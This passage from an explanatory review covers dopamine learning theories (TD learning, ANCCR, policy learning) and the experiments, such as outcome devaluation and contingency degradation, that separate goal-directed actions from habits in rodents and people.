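| Sometimes played a second tone while mice waited for the first tone's sugar | A dip at the second tone | A rise, smaller than the first |
| Silenced dopamine neurons from the second of two cues until the sugar came | No learning about the first cue | Every mouse learned, and dopamine rose at the first cue |

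The mice licked eagerly from the first drop of sugar, so they probably didn't have to learn to like it. A defender of TD therefore can't easily use such learning to explain the first result. The last result seems to conflict with the experiment by Maes and colleagues, in which silencing dopamine at a cue prevented rats from learning about a sound that came before it. But those rats got no food after the cue, whereas Jeong's mice got sugar and could connect it with the first cue directly.

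ANCCR also predicted when ramps should appear. In this theory, memory fades faster when events are more frequent, so an animal receiving frequent rewards remembers mainly the last part of a changing cue when each reward arrives. In *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025) played mice an eight-second tone before giving them sugar. Ramps appeared only when the tone changed in pitch and the gaps between trials were short, averaging 8 seconds instead of 55. The finding held in a second group of mice trained in the reverse order, and in a virtual corridor. Floeder and colleagues acknowledge that ANCCR has no simple explanation for why ramps weaken with practice in some navigation tasks.

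Supporters of TD replied that the tests had ruled out only simple versions of their theory. According to the Transmitter essay on the sudden jumps in the corridor, which came from the laboratory that ran that experiment, ANCCR fails to reproduce the experiment's results. According to the same essay, ANCCR also needs extra assumptions to explain why dopamine dips more when a likely reward is omitted than when an unlikely one is.

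### What the animal believes

Starkweather and Uchida describe how TD models can account for early juice by making values depend on what the animal believes. Many modern TD models do this with a *belief state*, a set of probabilities for the situations the animal might be in.

Babayan, Uchida and Gershman (2018), in *Belief state representation in the dopamine system*, tested the idea with 11 mice. The same odour preceded either 1 or 10 microlitres of sugar water, in blocks of five trials. In rare blocks, the amount was in between. If the mice had one prediction for the odour, their dopamine response should have risen steadily with the amount. If they were guessing which kind of block they were in, as the belief-state model proposes, 4 microlitres should have been more than they expected in what seemed a small-reward block, and 8 less than they expected in what seemed a large-reward block.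 By the second trial, the response no longer rose steadily. The mice then licked more in anticipation after the smaller in-between amounts and less after the larger ones, as the model predicted.

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) used belief states to argue against ANCCR in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. They taught mice that odour A led to water 75 per cent of the time. Forty per cent of all trials were blank, with no odour or water. They then split the mice into three groups. For 11 mice, water now arrived without warning on three quarters of the formerly blank trials. Another 12 got the same extra water, but a new odour, C, preceded it. A control group continued as before.

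In both groups that got extra water, odour A now preceded only half of the rewards, so a learner that looks back from rewards to the cues before them should have downgraded odour A equally in both. But anticipatory licking to odour A fell only in the mice that got unannounced water. The dopamine response to odour A also fell sharply in those mice, but much less in the mice that smelled odour C.

TD learning explains this through the value of waiting. The error at odour A is the value of the odour minus the value of the wait before it. If water may arrive at any moment, waiting is worth more, so the error is smaller. Mice that always smelled an odour before water could learn to expect nothing until the odour came. The licking data support this explanation, since only the mice given unannounced water licked more between trials.

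The explanation depends on how the model represents the wait. A version that perfectly timed the whole interval incorrectly predicted a drop in both groups. To avoid choosing the states by hand, Qian and colleagues trained recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one moment to the next, to predict reward by TD learning. The networks developed states much like those in the best hand-built model. *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary on the work, concludes that dopamine tracks prediction errors computed from belief states.

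### Erasing a memory

Namboodiri's group replied in January 2026 with *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026). The paper starts from the memory that survives in ANCCR when rewards stop. Animals that have stopped responding to a cue usually relearn quickly when the reward returns. If the surviving memory is p(cue | reward), giving rewards that the cue did not precede should erase it.

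Mice learned that two tones, A and B, each led to sugar half the time. One group then heard tone A without sugar until they stopped licking to it. A second group also heard tone A without sugar until they stopped licking, but these trials were mixed with others in which tone B still brought sugar. After both groups had also stopped responding to tone B, the experimenters went back to giving sugar half the time after each tone. The first group relearned tone A within a few trials. The second took as long as it had taken to learn the tone originally, and 40 per cent of its mice never relearned it.

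When the researchers silenced dopamine neurons for five seconds after each reward on tone B trials, the memory of tone A survived. Dopamine release after the reward therefore seems necessary for erasing the memory of an absent cue.

Models based on belief states can explain some of this. Perhaps the first group inferred that the rules had changed and kept the old memory for later, while the second group thought the old rules still applied and revised the memory. To test this, the researchers gave another group five daily sessions of tone A without sugar, followed by separate sessions of tone B with sugar. These mice had five sessions in which to infer new rules before the first reward came, yet they too relearned tone A slowly.

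Jeong and colleagues explain Qian's result differently. They suggest that mice may partly treat all odours that precede water as the same. When odour C announced the extra water, every reward still followed an odour, which could have protected odour A. They point out that Qian's mice learned about odour C unusually fast, as they should if they were generalising. The explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the result, and ANCCR did not originally include such generalisation. Both theories now need additions to fit the other side's data.

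### Ten times fewer lessons

In standard TD models, the modeller chooses how much an animal learns from each reward. In ANCCR, that amount depends on how often rewards come. The forecast combines p(cue | reward), which changes only at rewards, with the overall rates of rewards and cues, which change continuously. The forecast makes sense only if p(cue | reward) and these rates cover the same stretch of the past, so if rewards are ten times rarer, each one has to count ten times as much.

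In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) trained mice to associate a tone with sugar. Mice trained about once a minute needed 94 trials on average before they licked in anticipation, while those trained once every ten minutes needed 8.8. The total training time was about the same, so nine out of ten trials in the first group had apparently added nothing. The dopamine response to the tone showed the same tenfold difference, appearing after 36 trials in the first group and 3.6 in the second.

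Longer gaps could help for other reasons, such as fewer trials per day or more time in the chamber without sugar. The researchers matched each of these in mice trained once a minute, and the mice still learned slowly. In another test, the researchers rewarded only half of the tones, which doubled the time between rewards but not between tones. Those mice needed 45 rewards to learn instead of roughly 90.

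The rule did not hold when trials were an hour apart, as mice took 3.6 trials to learn instead of the predicted 1.3. A TD model also fits the data fairly well if its learning rate increases with the interval between rewards, although Burke and colleagues object that TD theory does not require this. The finding is still a problem for the simple account, and it comes from one of the simplest learning tasks there is. However, most of the evidence for ANCCR comes from the laboratory that proposed it.

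### Dopamine as the speed of learning

A third theory keeps reinforcement learning but gives dopamine a different role. In policy learning, the learner adjusts its way of acting directly, without first learning how much reward to expect. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (Coddington, Lindo and Dudman, 2023) describes how nine thirsty mice learned that a tone preceded sweetened water. The water came whatever they did, but they could collect it sooner by preparing to lick or by reacting faster. In the researchers' model, the error that guides learning is the difference between how quickly the mouse collected the water and how quickly it expected to. Dopamine sets how much the mouse changes its behaviour in response to that error, so it acts like the learning rate α in the TD update rule rather than the error δ.

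To separate the two, the researchers raised the dopamine response at the moment of reward to about twice its natural size. In five mice, they did this only on trials when the mouse had already started licking, and in six others, only on trials when it had not. If dopamine reinforces whatever the animal has just done, the first group should have licked more before the reward, but it licked less, and the second group licked more.

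The policy model predicts this odd result. A mouse that is already licking is doing about as well as it can, so surprises are usually disappointments, and extra dopamine makes it learn more from them. A mouse that has not prepared can only be pleasantly surprised, and extra dopamine makes it learn more from that.

Stronger stimulation reversed the effect. When the researchers used longer and more powerful light pulses on trials with licking, four mice licked more, as they would if dopamine were an error signal. In another experiment, a flash of light came to trigger dopamine when it was followed by a dopamine boost about five times larger than a natural response, but not when the boost was natural-sized. Some earlier evidence that dopamine teaches value may therefore reflect unnaturally strong stimulation. Steinberg and colleagues, for example, used one-second bursts. However, Campbell and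 colleagues matched their stimulation to the response to water and still found that an odour came to trigger dopamine, though only weakly. The groups in the licking experiment were also small. Joe Paton, a neuroscientist who did not help develop the original theory, told The Transmitter that policy learning and TD learning may both occur, in different parts of the brain.

### Can anything refute the TD account?

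Namboodiri complains that the TD account "could literally fit everything", because researchers can choose new states whenever the old ones fail. In his essay for The Transmitter he adds that the versions that explain dopamine ramps work very differently from those that explain other findings. If researchers credit every success to the whole family of models but blame each failure on a single version, no experiment can ever count against the family.

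Paton argues that refuting one prediction-error model does not refute them all. His group ran Namboodiri's tests on other prediction-error models and found that they could explain most of the data. Namboodiri accepts the logic but replies that a single model should explain the results of different studies, because an animal cannot switch algorithms from one study to the next.

Both have a point, and the next step is probably to test what all TD models have in common. The experiment with sudden jumps in the virtual corridor did this, because every TD model predicts that dopamine responds to a sudden change in value. Qian's networks help in another way. They had to learn their own states, which makes it harder for researchers to choose states that fit the result they want to explain.

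### What this changes for goals

If the TD account is right, animals use dopamine to learn how much reward to expect, and must learn what their actions bring about in some other way. The belief-state version weakens this conclusion slightly. Qian's networks learned something about the hidden structure of the task from prediction errors alone, because that structure helped them predict reward. But they learned only when water was likely, not what an action would produce.

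On ANCCR, dopamine helps to build a map of what causes what, which is much closer to the knowledge that goal-directed action requires. The map seems to distinguish between kinds of reward. When Burke and colleagues gave mice chocolate milk between trials with sugar, the milk barely affected how fast the mice learned about the sugar. In rats that had learned different cues for sugar and food pellets, Jeong and colleagues could erase the memory for one reward without erasing the memory for the other, which would not be possible if the rats had learned only a single number for reward. But most of these experiments used cues, not actions, and Jeong and colleagues leave open whether animals learn the effects of their actions in the same way. A rat can also know that a lever brings pellets without wanting any.

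The policy-learning account gives the least support to the idea that dopamine creates goals. A mouse could become very quick at collecting water without representing the water, much as Thorndike supposed. It would not be seeking dopamine either, since extra dopamine could make it less likely to repeat what it had just done.

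## How do experimenters tell a goal-directed action from a habit?

A mouse that hurries to collect its water may be acting to get the water or only responding to a tone. Neither dopamine recordings nor closer observation can show which. Psychologists therefore change something that should matter to an animal with a goal, such as whether it still likes the reward, and see whether its behaviour changes.

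### Belief and desire

In 1990, the psychologists Heyes and Dickinson proposed two criteria for a goal-directed action. *GOALIATH*, a later theory of goal-directed behaviour, restates them. The belief criterion requires evidence that the animal knows how its behaviour relates to the outcome, and the desire criterion requires evidence that it wants the outcome. A rat that knew what a lever did but had no appetite would have no reason to press it, and a rat that wanted pellets but didn't know the lever delivered them would have no reason to press that lever in particular.

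A rat that presses a lever and then walks to the food tray may meet neither criterion, even though it appears to meet both. The sight of the lever might simply trigger the press, as Thorndike believed. Or the lever might attract the rat because it signals food. Pavlovian conditioning makes animals approach such signals, sometimes even when approaching does them no good.

In *An approach through the looking-glass*, Hershberger (1986) placed each of 40 hungry chicks in a straight runway with a familiar food cup that moved in the same direction as the chick. For 20 chicks, the cup moved half as far as they did, so they could reach it by walking towards it, and they did well. For the other 20, it moved twice as far, so walking a metre towards the cup left it a metre further away. They could get the food only by walking away and letting the cup catch up, but they kept chasing it and driving it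 away. Although their running looked purposeful, they did not adjust it to its effect.

*GOALIATH* suggests that even the two criteria involve more theory than a definition of goals needs. But experimenters can test each one without first settling what beliefs and desires are made of.

### Changing what the food is worth

Outcome devaluation has three steps:

1. **Train.** A hungry rat learns to press a lever for pellets.
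2. **Devalue.** Away from the lever, the rat eats some pellets and then gets an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it feel ill. After a few repetitions it eats far fewer of them.
3. **Test.** The rat returns to the lever, and the experimenters count its presses. No pellets arrive.

The rat never falls ill after pressing, so a habit should survive the second step. Drummond and Niv explain in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* that the test has to be unrewarded so that it measures only what the rat had already learned. If pellets did arrive, a rat with no idea what the lever produced would press, get a disgusting pellet, and press less from then on. Experimenters would see the same drop in pressing as in a goal-directed rat, even though this rat had learned by ordinary trial and error during the test.

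This problem arises in practice. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained rats to perform two actions in a fixed order for sugar water, then devalued it for some of them by making them ill. In an unrewarded test, these rats performed the first action as often as the comparison rats did. When the sugar water returned in a later session, they began at about the same rate as the comparison rats but quickly cut back on both actions. From the rewarded session alone, the researchers would have concluded that devaluation affected both actions alike.

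Experimenters also need a comparison group, because rats press less and less when no food comes, whether or not they still want it, and illness might put them off eating or off the whole chamber. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, addressed both problems. Their hungry rats earned one kind of food by pressing and received another kind regardless of what they did. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated strictly within each session in another. The experimenters then gave one group an aversion to the food it had earned and the control group an aversion to the free food.

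In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control group in the unrewarded test. Both groups had learned to dislike a food they knew from training, so a general dislike of the situation cannot explain the difference. A weaker aversion in the control group cannot explain it either, because later retraining tests showed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The rats must have learned which food went with pressing, and neither Thorndike's theory nor a cached value for pressing includes that knowledge.

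Experimenters can also devalue a food by letting the animal eat its fill. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) trained mice to press a lever for a chocolate or a vanilla drink. Each mouse then had two ten-minute tests in which pressing earned no reward. Before one test it had 45 minutes of free access to the flavour it had worked for, and before the other it had the same access to the other flavour. Since the mice were full both times, any difference in pressing had to come from the flavour. Mice with little training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had earned.

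### Breaking the link between action and food

Devaluation changes how much the animal wants the outcome. Contingency degradation leaves the outcome alone and changes whether the action makes any difference.

Imagine a session of 600 seconds in which a rat presses once in each of 200 seconds. Each press has a 5 per cent chance of producing a pellet, and pellets never come otherwise, so the rat earns about 10. The experimenters then add free pellets, with a 5 per cent chance in every second without a press. The rat still gets about 10 pellets after presses, but now gets about 20 more in the other 400 seconds. It would get the same 30 if it pressed all the time or never pressed at all. One common measure of the action's effect is

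ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press)

which falls from 0.05 − 0 = 0.05 to 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.

Food still follows a press exactly as often as before, so a learner that only strengthened pressing each time food followed it would keep pressing. A rat that keeps track of what pressing causes should stop.

But free food also fills the rat up and keeps it busy at the tray, so the rat might press less even if it doesn't know that pressing causes food to arrive. Experimenters can control for this by giving the rat two actions, such as pressing a lever for pellets and pulling a chain for sugar water, and then adding only free pellets. A full or distracted rat should do less of both, but a rat that knows what each action produces should mainly press the lever less, because pulling the chain is still the only way to get sugar water.

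Even then, the result is weaker evidence of knowledge than a drop after devaluation. Food keeps coming while the contingency changes, so the rat has many chances to learn by trial and error. A learner with only cached values could store one value for pressing and another for waiting. Free pellets would raise the value of waiting until pressing had no advantage, much as unannounced water made waiting more valuable for Qian and colleagues' mice.

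Some laboratories go further and make the action prevent the reward. In the experiment by Manusky and colleagues, a drink arrived automatically every 20 seconds, but any lever press restarted the 20-second wait. A mouse that did not press for the whole hour could collect about 180 drinks, while one that pressed every 19 seconds would get none. A day later, the researchers measured pressing for ten minutes without any drink to see whether the mice had retained what they learned. Mice with little training readily cut down their pressing. This kind of test is less useful with human participants, as Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*.

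### How a goal gets its worth

Surprisingly often, rats don't work less for food when they become less hungry. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press for pellets, then made them less hungry before an unrewarded test. This had no detectable effect on their pressing unless they had already eaten the pellets in the less hungry state. Likewise, rats that learn to press for a new food while full do not press more when hungry unless they have already eaten that food while hungry.

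*Motivational control of goal-directed action* (1994) proposes that an animal has to learn what the outcome of its action is worth in a given state, such as hunger, by encountering the outcome in that state. Dickinson and Balleine named this incentive learning. On their account, hunger does not act directly on the value that the animal assigns to the outcome, though a change in hunger can alter Pavlovian influences without any such experience.

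Illness seems to work in a similar way. Balleine and colleagues compared two explanations of how falling ill after drinking sugar water affects a rat. The sugar might become a signal of illness, in which case a single bad experience should be enough to make the rat stop working for it. Or the illness might create a latent aversion, which the rat discovers only when it next tastes the sugar. In several experiments, they gave thirsty rats one session of pressing a lever for sugar water and one injection to make them ill. Only the rats that tasted the sugar again before the test pressed less.

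Robert Rescorla, whose learning rule preceded TD learning, got a different result in the 1990s. Hungry rats earned pellets with one action and sugar solution with another, and fell ill once after consuming one of the two. They then performed the action that had earned that food less often, even though they had not tasted it since.

Balleine and colleagues noticed that rats in their own chambers had to push open a panel to reach the food after pressing the lever. Rescorla's chambers had no panel, so the lever or chain was the last step before the food. They suspected that the last step follows different rules, so they removed the panel and required two actions in sequence. Half of the 16 rats had to pull a chain and then press a lever, and the other half had to do the reverse. Eight rats received lithium chloride immediately after one 30-minute session with sugar water. The other eight received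 it six hours after the session, which earlier work had shown was too late to devalue the sugar.

The next day, the rats that had been ill straight after the sugar did less of the second action than the others but just as much of the first. In a follow-up experiment, all the rats received the injection immediately after the sugar, and half then tasted the sugar again while the rest tasted water. Tasting the sugar again reduced the first action but didn't affect the second.

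Balleine and colleagues conclude that a Pavlovian process influences the action closest to the food, while the value the rat has learned by tasting the food controls the earlier action. This explains both their own earlier results and Rescorla's. It also means that a drop in pressing next to the food tray may not be a sign of goal-directed action. Re-tasting is less of a problem for the 1981 experiments, because Adams and Dickinson paired the food with illness several times, so the rats had the chance to discover that they no longer liked it.

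Drummond and Niv interpret a similar experiment with hunger differently. They suggest that the first action was a habit, because planning becomes less reliable the further away the food is. But according to Balleine and colleagues, rats in that experiment also did the first action less often once they had tasted the pellets while full, which should not happen if the action was a habit.

Incentive learning complicates the desire criterion. A rat acts on the value it last found the food to have in a similar state. This value can be out of date, so the rat may work for pellets that it would then leave uneaten. The value of a goal is therefore stored too, but it is attached to the food rather than to the action, so a single new taste of the food can change any action the rat knows for getting it.

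The rat learns what the pellet is worth by eating it, not by having its pressing reinforced. Reward may well be involved when the rat tastes the pellet, but the law of effect is about responses and doesn't cover learning the value of a food.

### Removing one kind of control and leaving the other

If goal-directed actions and habits rely on different brain circuits, damage to one circuit should leave the other controlling behaviour. Drummond and Niv review an experiment in which researchers destroyed the prelimbic cortex, a region near the front of the brain, in some rats and the neighbouring infralimbic cortex in others. A third group had surgery without brain damage. All the rats learned to press a different lever for a different reward in each of two chambers. They earned about 500 rewards from one lever during training and only 50 from the other.

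Before each test, the rats had an hour of free access to one of the rewards. The researchers then measured unrewarded pressing on both levers and compared it with pressing after the rats had filled up on the other reward:

| Rats | Lever that had earned 50 rewards | Lever that had earned about 500 rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No brain damage | Pressed less for the devalued reward | No difference |
| Prelimbic damage | No difference | No difference |
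| Infralimbic damage | Pressed less for the devalued reward | Pressed less for the devalued reward |

The intact rats apparently pressed the little-used lever to get a particular food and the familiar one out of habit. Prelimbic damage removed goal-directed control, and infralimbic damage prevented habit from taking over.

By the end of training, the three groups pressed at similar rates on both levers, so an observer could not have picked out the rats that were pressing without regard to the food. The rats with prelimbic damage still knew what the food was worth. Like the other groups, they ate much less of the reward they had just filled up on and visited the food tray less, but they did not use this knowledge when pressing the levers.

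Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004), in *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, looked for the circuit behind habits in the striatum. They trained rats on an interval schedule, which tends to produce habits. On this schedule, a lever press earns sugar only after some time has passed, so pressing faster gains little. They then devalued the sugar for some of the rats by pairing it with illness. Intact rats and rats with damage to the dorsolateral (upper, outer) striatum cut their drinking of the devalued sugar by similar amounts. In the unrewarded test, the intact rats kept pressing, but the rats with dorsolateral damage pressed less.

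A second experiment added rats with damage to the dorsomedial (upper, inner) striatum. Only the rats with dorsolateral damage pressed significantly less after devaluation, so not all damage to the striatum stops habits. The experiment could not show what the dorsomedial striatum does, because the intact rats also ignored the devaluation and so had no goal-directed pressing for the damage to disrupt. Drummond and Niv place the dorsomedial striatum, together with the prelimbic cortex, in the circuit for goal-directed action.

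Damage is permanent and can have effects far from its site, so it helps that Manusky and colleagues got a similar result by silencing dorsolateral neurons with a drug, after using a virus to make the neurons sensitive to it. Mice with long training were otherwise insensitive to devaluation and to the rule that pressing delays the drink, but silencing these neurons restored their sensitivity to both.

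According to Drummond and Niv, dopamine adjusts learning in the dorsolateral circuit, and blocking its transmission there during training keeps rats sensitive to devaluation, as damage to the circuit does. Learning in the goal-directed circuit seems not to depend on dopamine, although they warn that this may be an oversimplification. This is the most awkward finding for the argument from dopamine because, if they are right, learning from reward prediction errors best fits the part of the brain that produces habits.

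The roles of the brain regions are less clear-cut than the table suggests. *Coordination des actions et des habitudes*, a French study of rats, used temporary inactivation to separate learning from performance. It concludes that the prelimbic cortex is crucial while a rat acquires a goal-directed action, but only temporarily. In *The role of the rat medial prefrontal cortex in adapting to changes*, Coutureau, Esclassan and colleagues (2012) damaged the wider region that includes the prelimbic cortex and found that it was not critical for adjusting to changes in what an action brings about. So a rat might fail a test of desire but pass a test of belief. Researchers who use only one of these tests should be careful about calling an animal goal-directed or habitual in general.

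### What a pass and a failure mean

A person or animal can fail a devaluation test without acting from habit. The food may not have lost enough of its appeal, and someone who still wants another crisp has reason to keep working for one. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue in *The evaluation of devaluation* that weak devaluation leads researchers to mistake people's goal-directed actions for habits. A rat may also not have tasted the food since its own state changed, or may apply what it learned only in the place where it learned it. In one set of experiments in the French study, when devaluation took place outside the training context, rats were insensitive to it. Careful researchers therefore check that the animal refuses the food, ideally in the test chamber.

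Passing a devaluation test is more informative than failing one. If the controls are good, an action that becomes less frequent after devaluation depends on some representation of its outcome, meaning a state inside the animal that carries information about which outcome to expect and lets that outcome's current value affect the choice. Heyes and Dickinson claimed only that their criteria were useful in practice. They accepted that nobody can test a single belief in isolation, because a determined sceptic can always save a rival explanation by changing some other assumption.

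A rat can pass this test without imagining the future step by step. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) describes a shortcut called the successor representation. For each situation, the learner stores how often it can expect to reach every other situation, with later visits discounted. It then multiplies each expectation by what that situation is worth now. Suppose a rat at the lever is two steps from eating and the discount factor is 0.9. Its stored expectation of eating is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so if a pellet is worth 1, being at the lever is worth 0.81. Once the rat has found that pellets are worth −1, the lever is worth −0.81, and the rat can avoid it at once without simulating anything. The shortcut fails when the layout changes. If the rat sees the experimenters disconnect the feeder, the stored 0.81 is wrong, and the rat may need more experience to correct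 it.

A rat could pass all of these tests without being able to plan far ahead, because most of them put only one or two actions between the animal and its food. The tests also measure lever presses rather than experience, so they leave open whether the rat is conscious of wanting anything. And they provide little evidence about whether its values are stable. Devaluation works because a few bad meals can turn a goal into something to avoid.

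The devaluation test also cannot show whether a rat's goal is the pellets or the reward signal. Making the pellets sickening lowers their value and presumably also the reward signal the rat can expect from eating them, so the rat would stop pressing the lever whichever of the two it wanted.

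## Does more reinforcement make behaviour less goal-directed?

In the classic experiments, more reinforcement made behaviour less goal-directed, the opposite of what one might expect if reinforcement creates goal-directed minds. Adams, who had run the 1981 devaluation experiments with Dickinson, reported in 1982 that rats with moderate training pressed a lever less after its food was devalued, but rats with extended training kept pressing. The long-trained rats had earned far more food by pressing, yet their pressing depended less on whether they wanted the food. *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (Perez and Dickinson, 2019) lists several later experiments that agree with Adams's result and several that do not.

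### Two ways to pay for a press

The rule that determines when a press produces food also matters. On a ratio schedule, every press has the same chance of producing a pellet, however long the rat has waited. On an interval schedule, a press produces a pellet only after some time has passed, just as a flower takes time to refill with nectar.

The first attempts to show that devaluation reduces lever pressing all used interval schedules, and all failed. Adams and Dickinson succeeded with a ratio schedule. In 1983, Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams tested whether the schedule had made the difference. They compared ratio-trained and interval-trained rats, matching the chance of food per press in one comparison and the number of pellets per minute in another. Both times, devaluation reduced pressing only in the ratio-trained rats, so neither factor could explain the difference.

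Perez and Dickinson's explanation starts from how a rat's pressing rate affects the number of pellets it gets. Suppose one press in 11 produces a pellet on the ratio schedule. On the interval schedule, a new pellet becomes available an average of 30 seconds after the rat collects the last one, and stays available until the next press. If a rat makes B presses a minute at random moments, it gets B/11 pellets a minute on the ratio schedule. On the interval schedule, each pellet takes an average of half a minute to become available and the rat takes another 1/B minutes, on average, to press, so it gets 1/(0.5 + 1/B) pellets a minute.

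| Presses per minute | Pellets per minute, ratio schedule | Pellets per minute, interval schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.67 |
| 20 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| 40 | 3.64 | 1.90 |
| 60 | 5.45 | 1.94 |

At 20 presses a minute, both schedules deliver pellets at the same rate. If the rat doubles its speed, it gets twice as many pellets on the ratio schedule but only about 5 per cent more on the interval schedule. That is one extra pellet every 11 or 12 minutes, which the rat would hardly notice.

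### The rate-correlation account

Perez and Dickinson propose that a rat remembers how many presses and pellets there were in each recent stretch of time, and tracks how closely the two numbers rise and fall together. The higher this correlation, the stronger the goal-directed control. In their simulations, the memory covered 20 stretches of 20 seconds each. A separate habit system uses reward prediction errors to strengthen or weaken the tendency to press, and its strength is added to that of the goal-directed system.

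By the third simulated session, goal-directed strength had reached about 0.4 on the ratio schedule and was close to zero on the interval schedule, although the chance of food per press was the same. Adding goal-directed strength to habit strength also fits a detail of the 1983 results. After devaluation, the ratio-trained rats pressed about as much as the interval-trained rats, as if they had lost the goal-directed part of their pressing and had as much habit left as the interval-trained rats.

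The same mechanism can explain the effect of long training. As the habit grows, the rat presses at a steadier rate. Once every stretch of time contains about the same number of presses, the rat gets no evidence about whether pressing more brings more food, even on a ratio schedule. The correlation it experiences between pressing and food therefore falls, which weakens goal-directed control.

Experiments with people give the account some support. In a 2001 experiment that Perez and Dickinson review, people played an investment game and judged a key press to be more effective on a ratio schedule than on a matched interval schedule. *Instrumental behavior in humans is sensitive to the correlation* (2020) reports that people also respond more on ratio schedules. But the model wrongly predicts that the difference in pressing speed between the schedules will disappear with long training. Perez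 and Dickinson suggest that the difference persists because interval schedules reward pauses between presses, an effect their model leaves out.

### The wrong direction for the argument from dopamine

The argument from dopamine requires reinforcement to build goal-directed control, but this evidence suggests that further reinforcement of the same action can weaken that control. In Perez and Dickinson's theory, prediction errors train only the habit, while goal-directed control depends on a correlation that the rat calculates separately. The theory assumes this division, so the division is not independent evidence about dopamine. Early pellets also have a different role from later ones, because a rat has to earn some food before it can learn that pressing produces food.

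The number of rewards does not by itself determine whether behaviour becomes habitual either. In a 2010 experiment by Kosaki and Dickinson, rats could press one lever for grain pellets and another for sugar solution, both on interval schedules. After 20 sessions, they still pressed less for whichever food the experimenters had devalued. Rats that had only one lever and received the other food for free did not adjust their pressing in this way. The rats with two levers switched between them about every ten seconds, so presses and food on each lever kept rising and falling together. In another experiment, rats that earned the same food with two actions did form habits. The theory predicts this too, because the rat gets that food at much the same rate whichever action it is performing. *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* also found that rats easily stayed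 goal-directed, even after many rewards, when their training mixed several schedules and outcomes.

Correlation is not the only proposed explanation. When the interval between available pellets is fixed instead of random, rats tend to stay goal-directed. Perez and Dickinson point out that these rats slow down after each pellet and speed up as the next one approaches, which keeps the correlation high. *Sustaining temporal attention prevents habit expression during operant learning in rats* instead attributes the result to the attention rats need to keep track of time. When the experimenters supplied cues that made a fixed 60-second interval easier to judge, the rats did develop habits. Hunger also matters. According to *Food Restriction Level and Reinforcement Schedule Differentially Influence Behavior*, how much food mice get outside the task affects their behaviour at least as much as the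 schedule does.

Manusky and colleagues' experiment on head-fixed mice is one of the cleaner recent tests of training length, because all 27 animals were trained on the same schedule. At first, for about five days on average, every press produced a drink. The mice then had one day on an interval schedule averaging 15 seconds, followed by either two or seven days on one averaging 30 seconds. Only the two-day mice were sensitive to devaluation, and the seven-day mice collected fewer drinks when pressing delayed delivery.

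Five extra days were therefore enough to change how the mice behaved. But the two-day mice were also on an interval schedule, which should support little goal-directed control according to the rate-correlation account. Perhaps they were still relying on what they had learned when every press produced a reward.

### Five failures with people

By 2018, only one experiment, published by Tricomi and colleagues in 2009, had shown that longer training makes people's actions more habitual. In it, 31 people pressed keys to earn two snacks, for either one day or three. They then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. The one-day group pressed less for that snack afterwards, while the three-day group kept pressing.

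de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe five experiments, run between 2011 and 2016, that failed to find such an effect. Two used the snack task itself. One used a computer task with rewards, and two trained people to avoid something unpleasant. In one of the avoidance experiments, 74 students learned to press a left or right foot pedal to prevent an electric shock to the wrist on that side. Some had two trials with each warning signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the participants that no more shocks would come there. Those with more training were no more likely to keep pressing the pedal for that wrist.

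Thirty-three trials is not much practice, but the snack experiments used the same three days of training as the original. Judging by the size of the original effect, 16 people would be enough to detect it, and de Wit and colleagues aimed for at least 24 in each group. Two other research groups later repeated the snack experiment, one of them at several sites, and also found no effect of training length.

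In at least one experiment, longer training did make people less sensitive to devaluation. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes this experiment, a game that people played on their phones in daily life. However, the most engaged players were more likely to stay goal-directed, although they had received more training and more rewards than the others. If reward alone made behaviour less goal-directed, these players should have been the most habitual.

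### Habits under time pressure

People may form habits but override them when they have time to think. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* (Frölich, Esmeyer and colleagues, 2023) summarises a task that Hardwick and colleagues used to test this in 2019. Participants learned which of four keys to press for each of four pictures. One group practised for 4,000 trials over four days, while the other stopped once they knew the keys, after about 40 trials on average. The experimenters then swapped the correct keys for two of the pictures and controlled how long people had to prepare each response.

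When time was short, the group with 4,000 trials pressed the old key more often than the group with 40. The groups did not differ when people had more than 600 milliseconds, so a test without time pressure would not have revealed the tendency left by long practice.

The experiment did not change the value of any outcome, though, so it shows that an old response can persist, not that people ignored a reward's value. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) compared the two directly. All participants practised for 1,440 trials over six days. Afterwards, 28 of them had to switch responses for two of four pictures, while 29 others had to stop responding to two pictures because the reward that followed had lost its value. Everyone had between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare.

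In the switching task, old responses were 28 percentage points less common with the longest preparation times than with the shortest. But in the devaluation task, people responded slightly more for the worthless reward when they had more time. A measure that corrected for their general readiness to respond fell only slightly with more time. Holding back a response may be easier than replacing it with another, which would make time pressure matter less. Since everyone had the same amount of practice, the experiment cannot show how much of either pattern came from long training.

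Researchers are also looking for ways to reveal habits without rushing people. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* presents a task that produces inflexible responding within about an hour. The researchers had to exclude about half of the participants in the first version and about 30 per cent in a later one. They have not yet checked whether the task's results agree with those of other habit tasks.

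### When finding nothing counts as finding a habit

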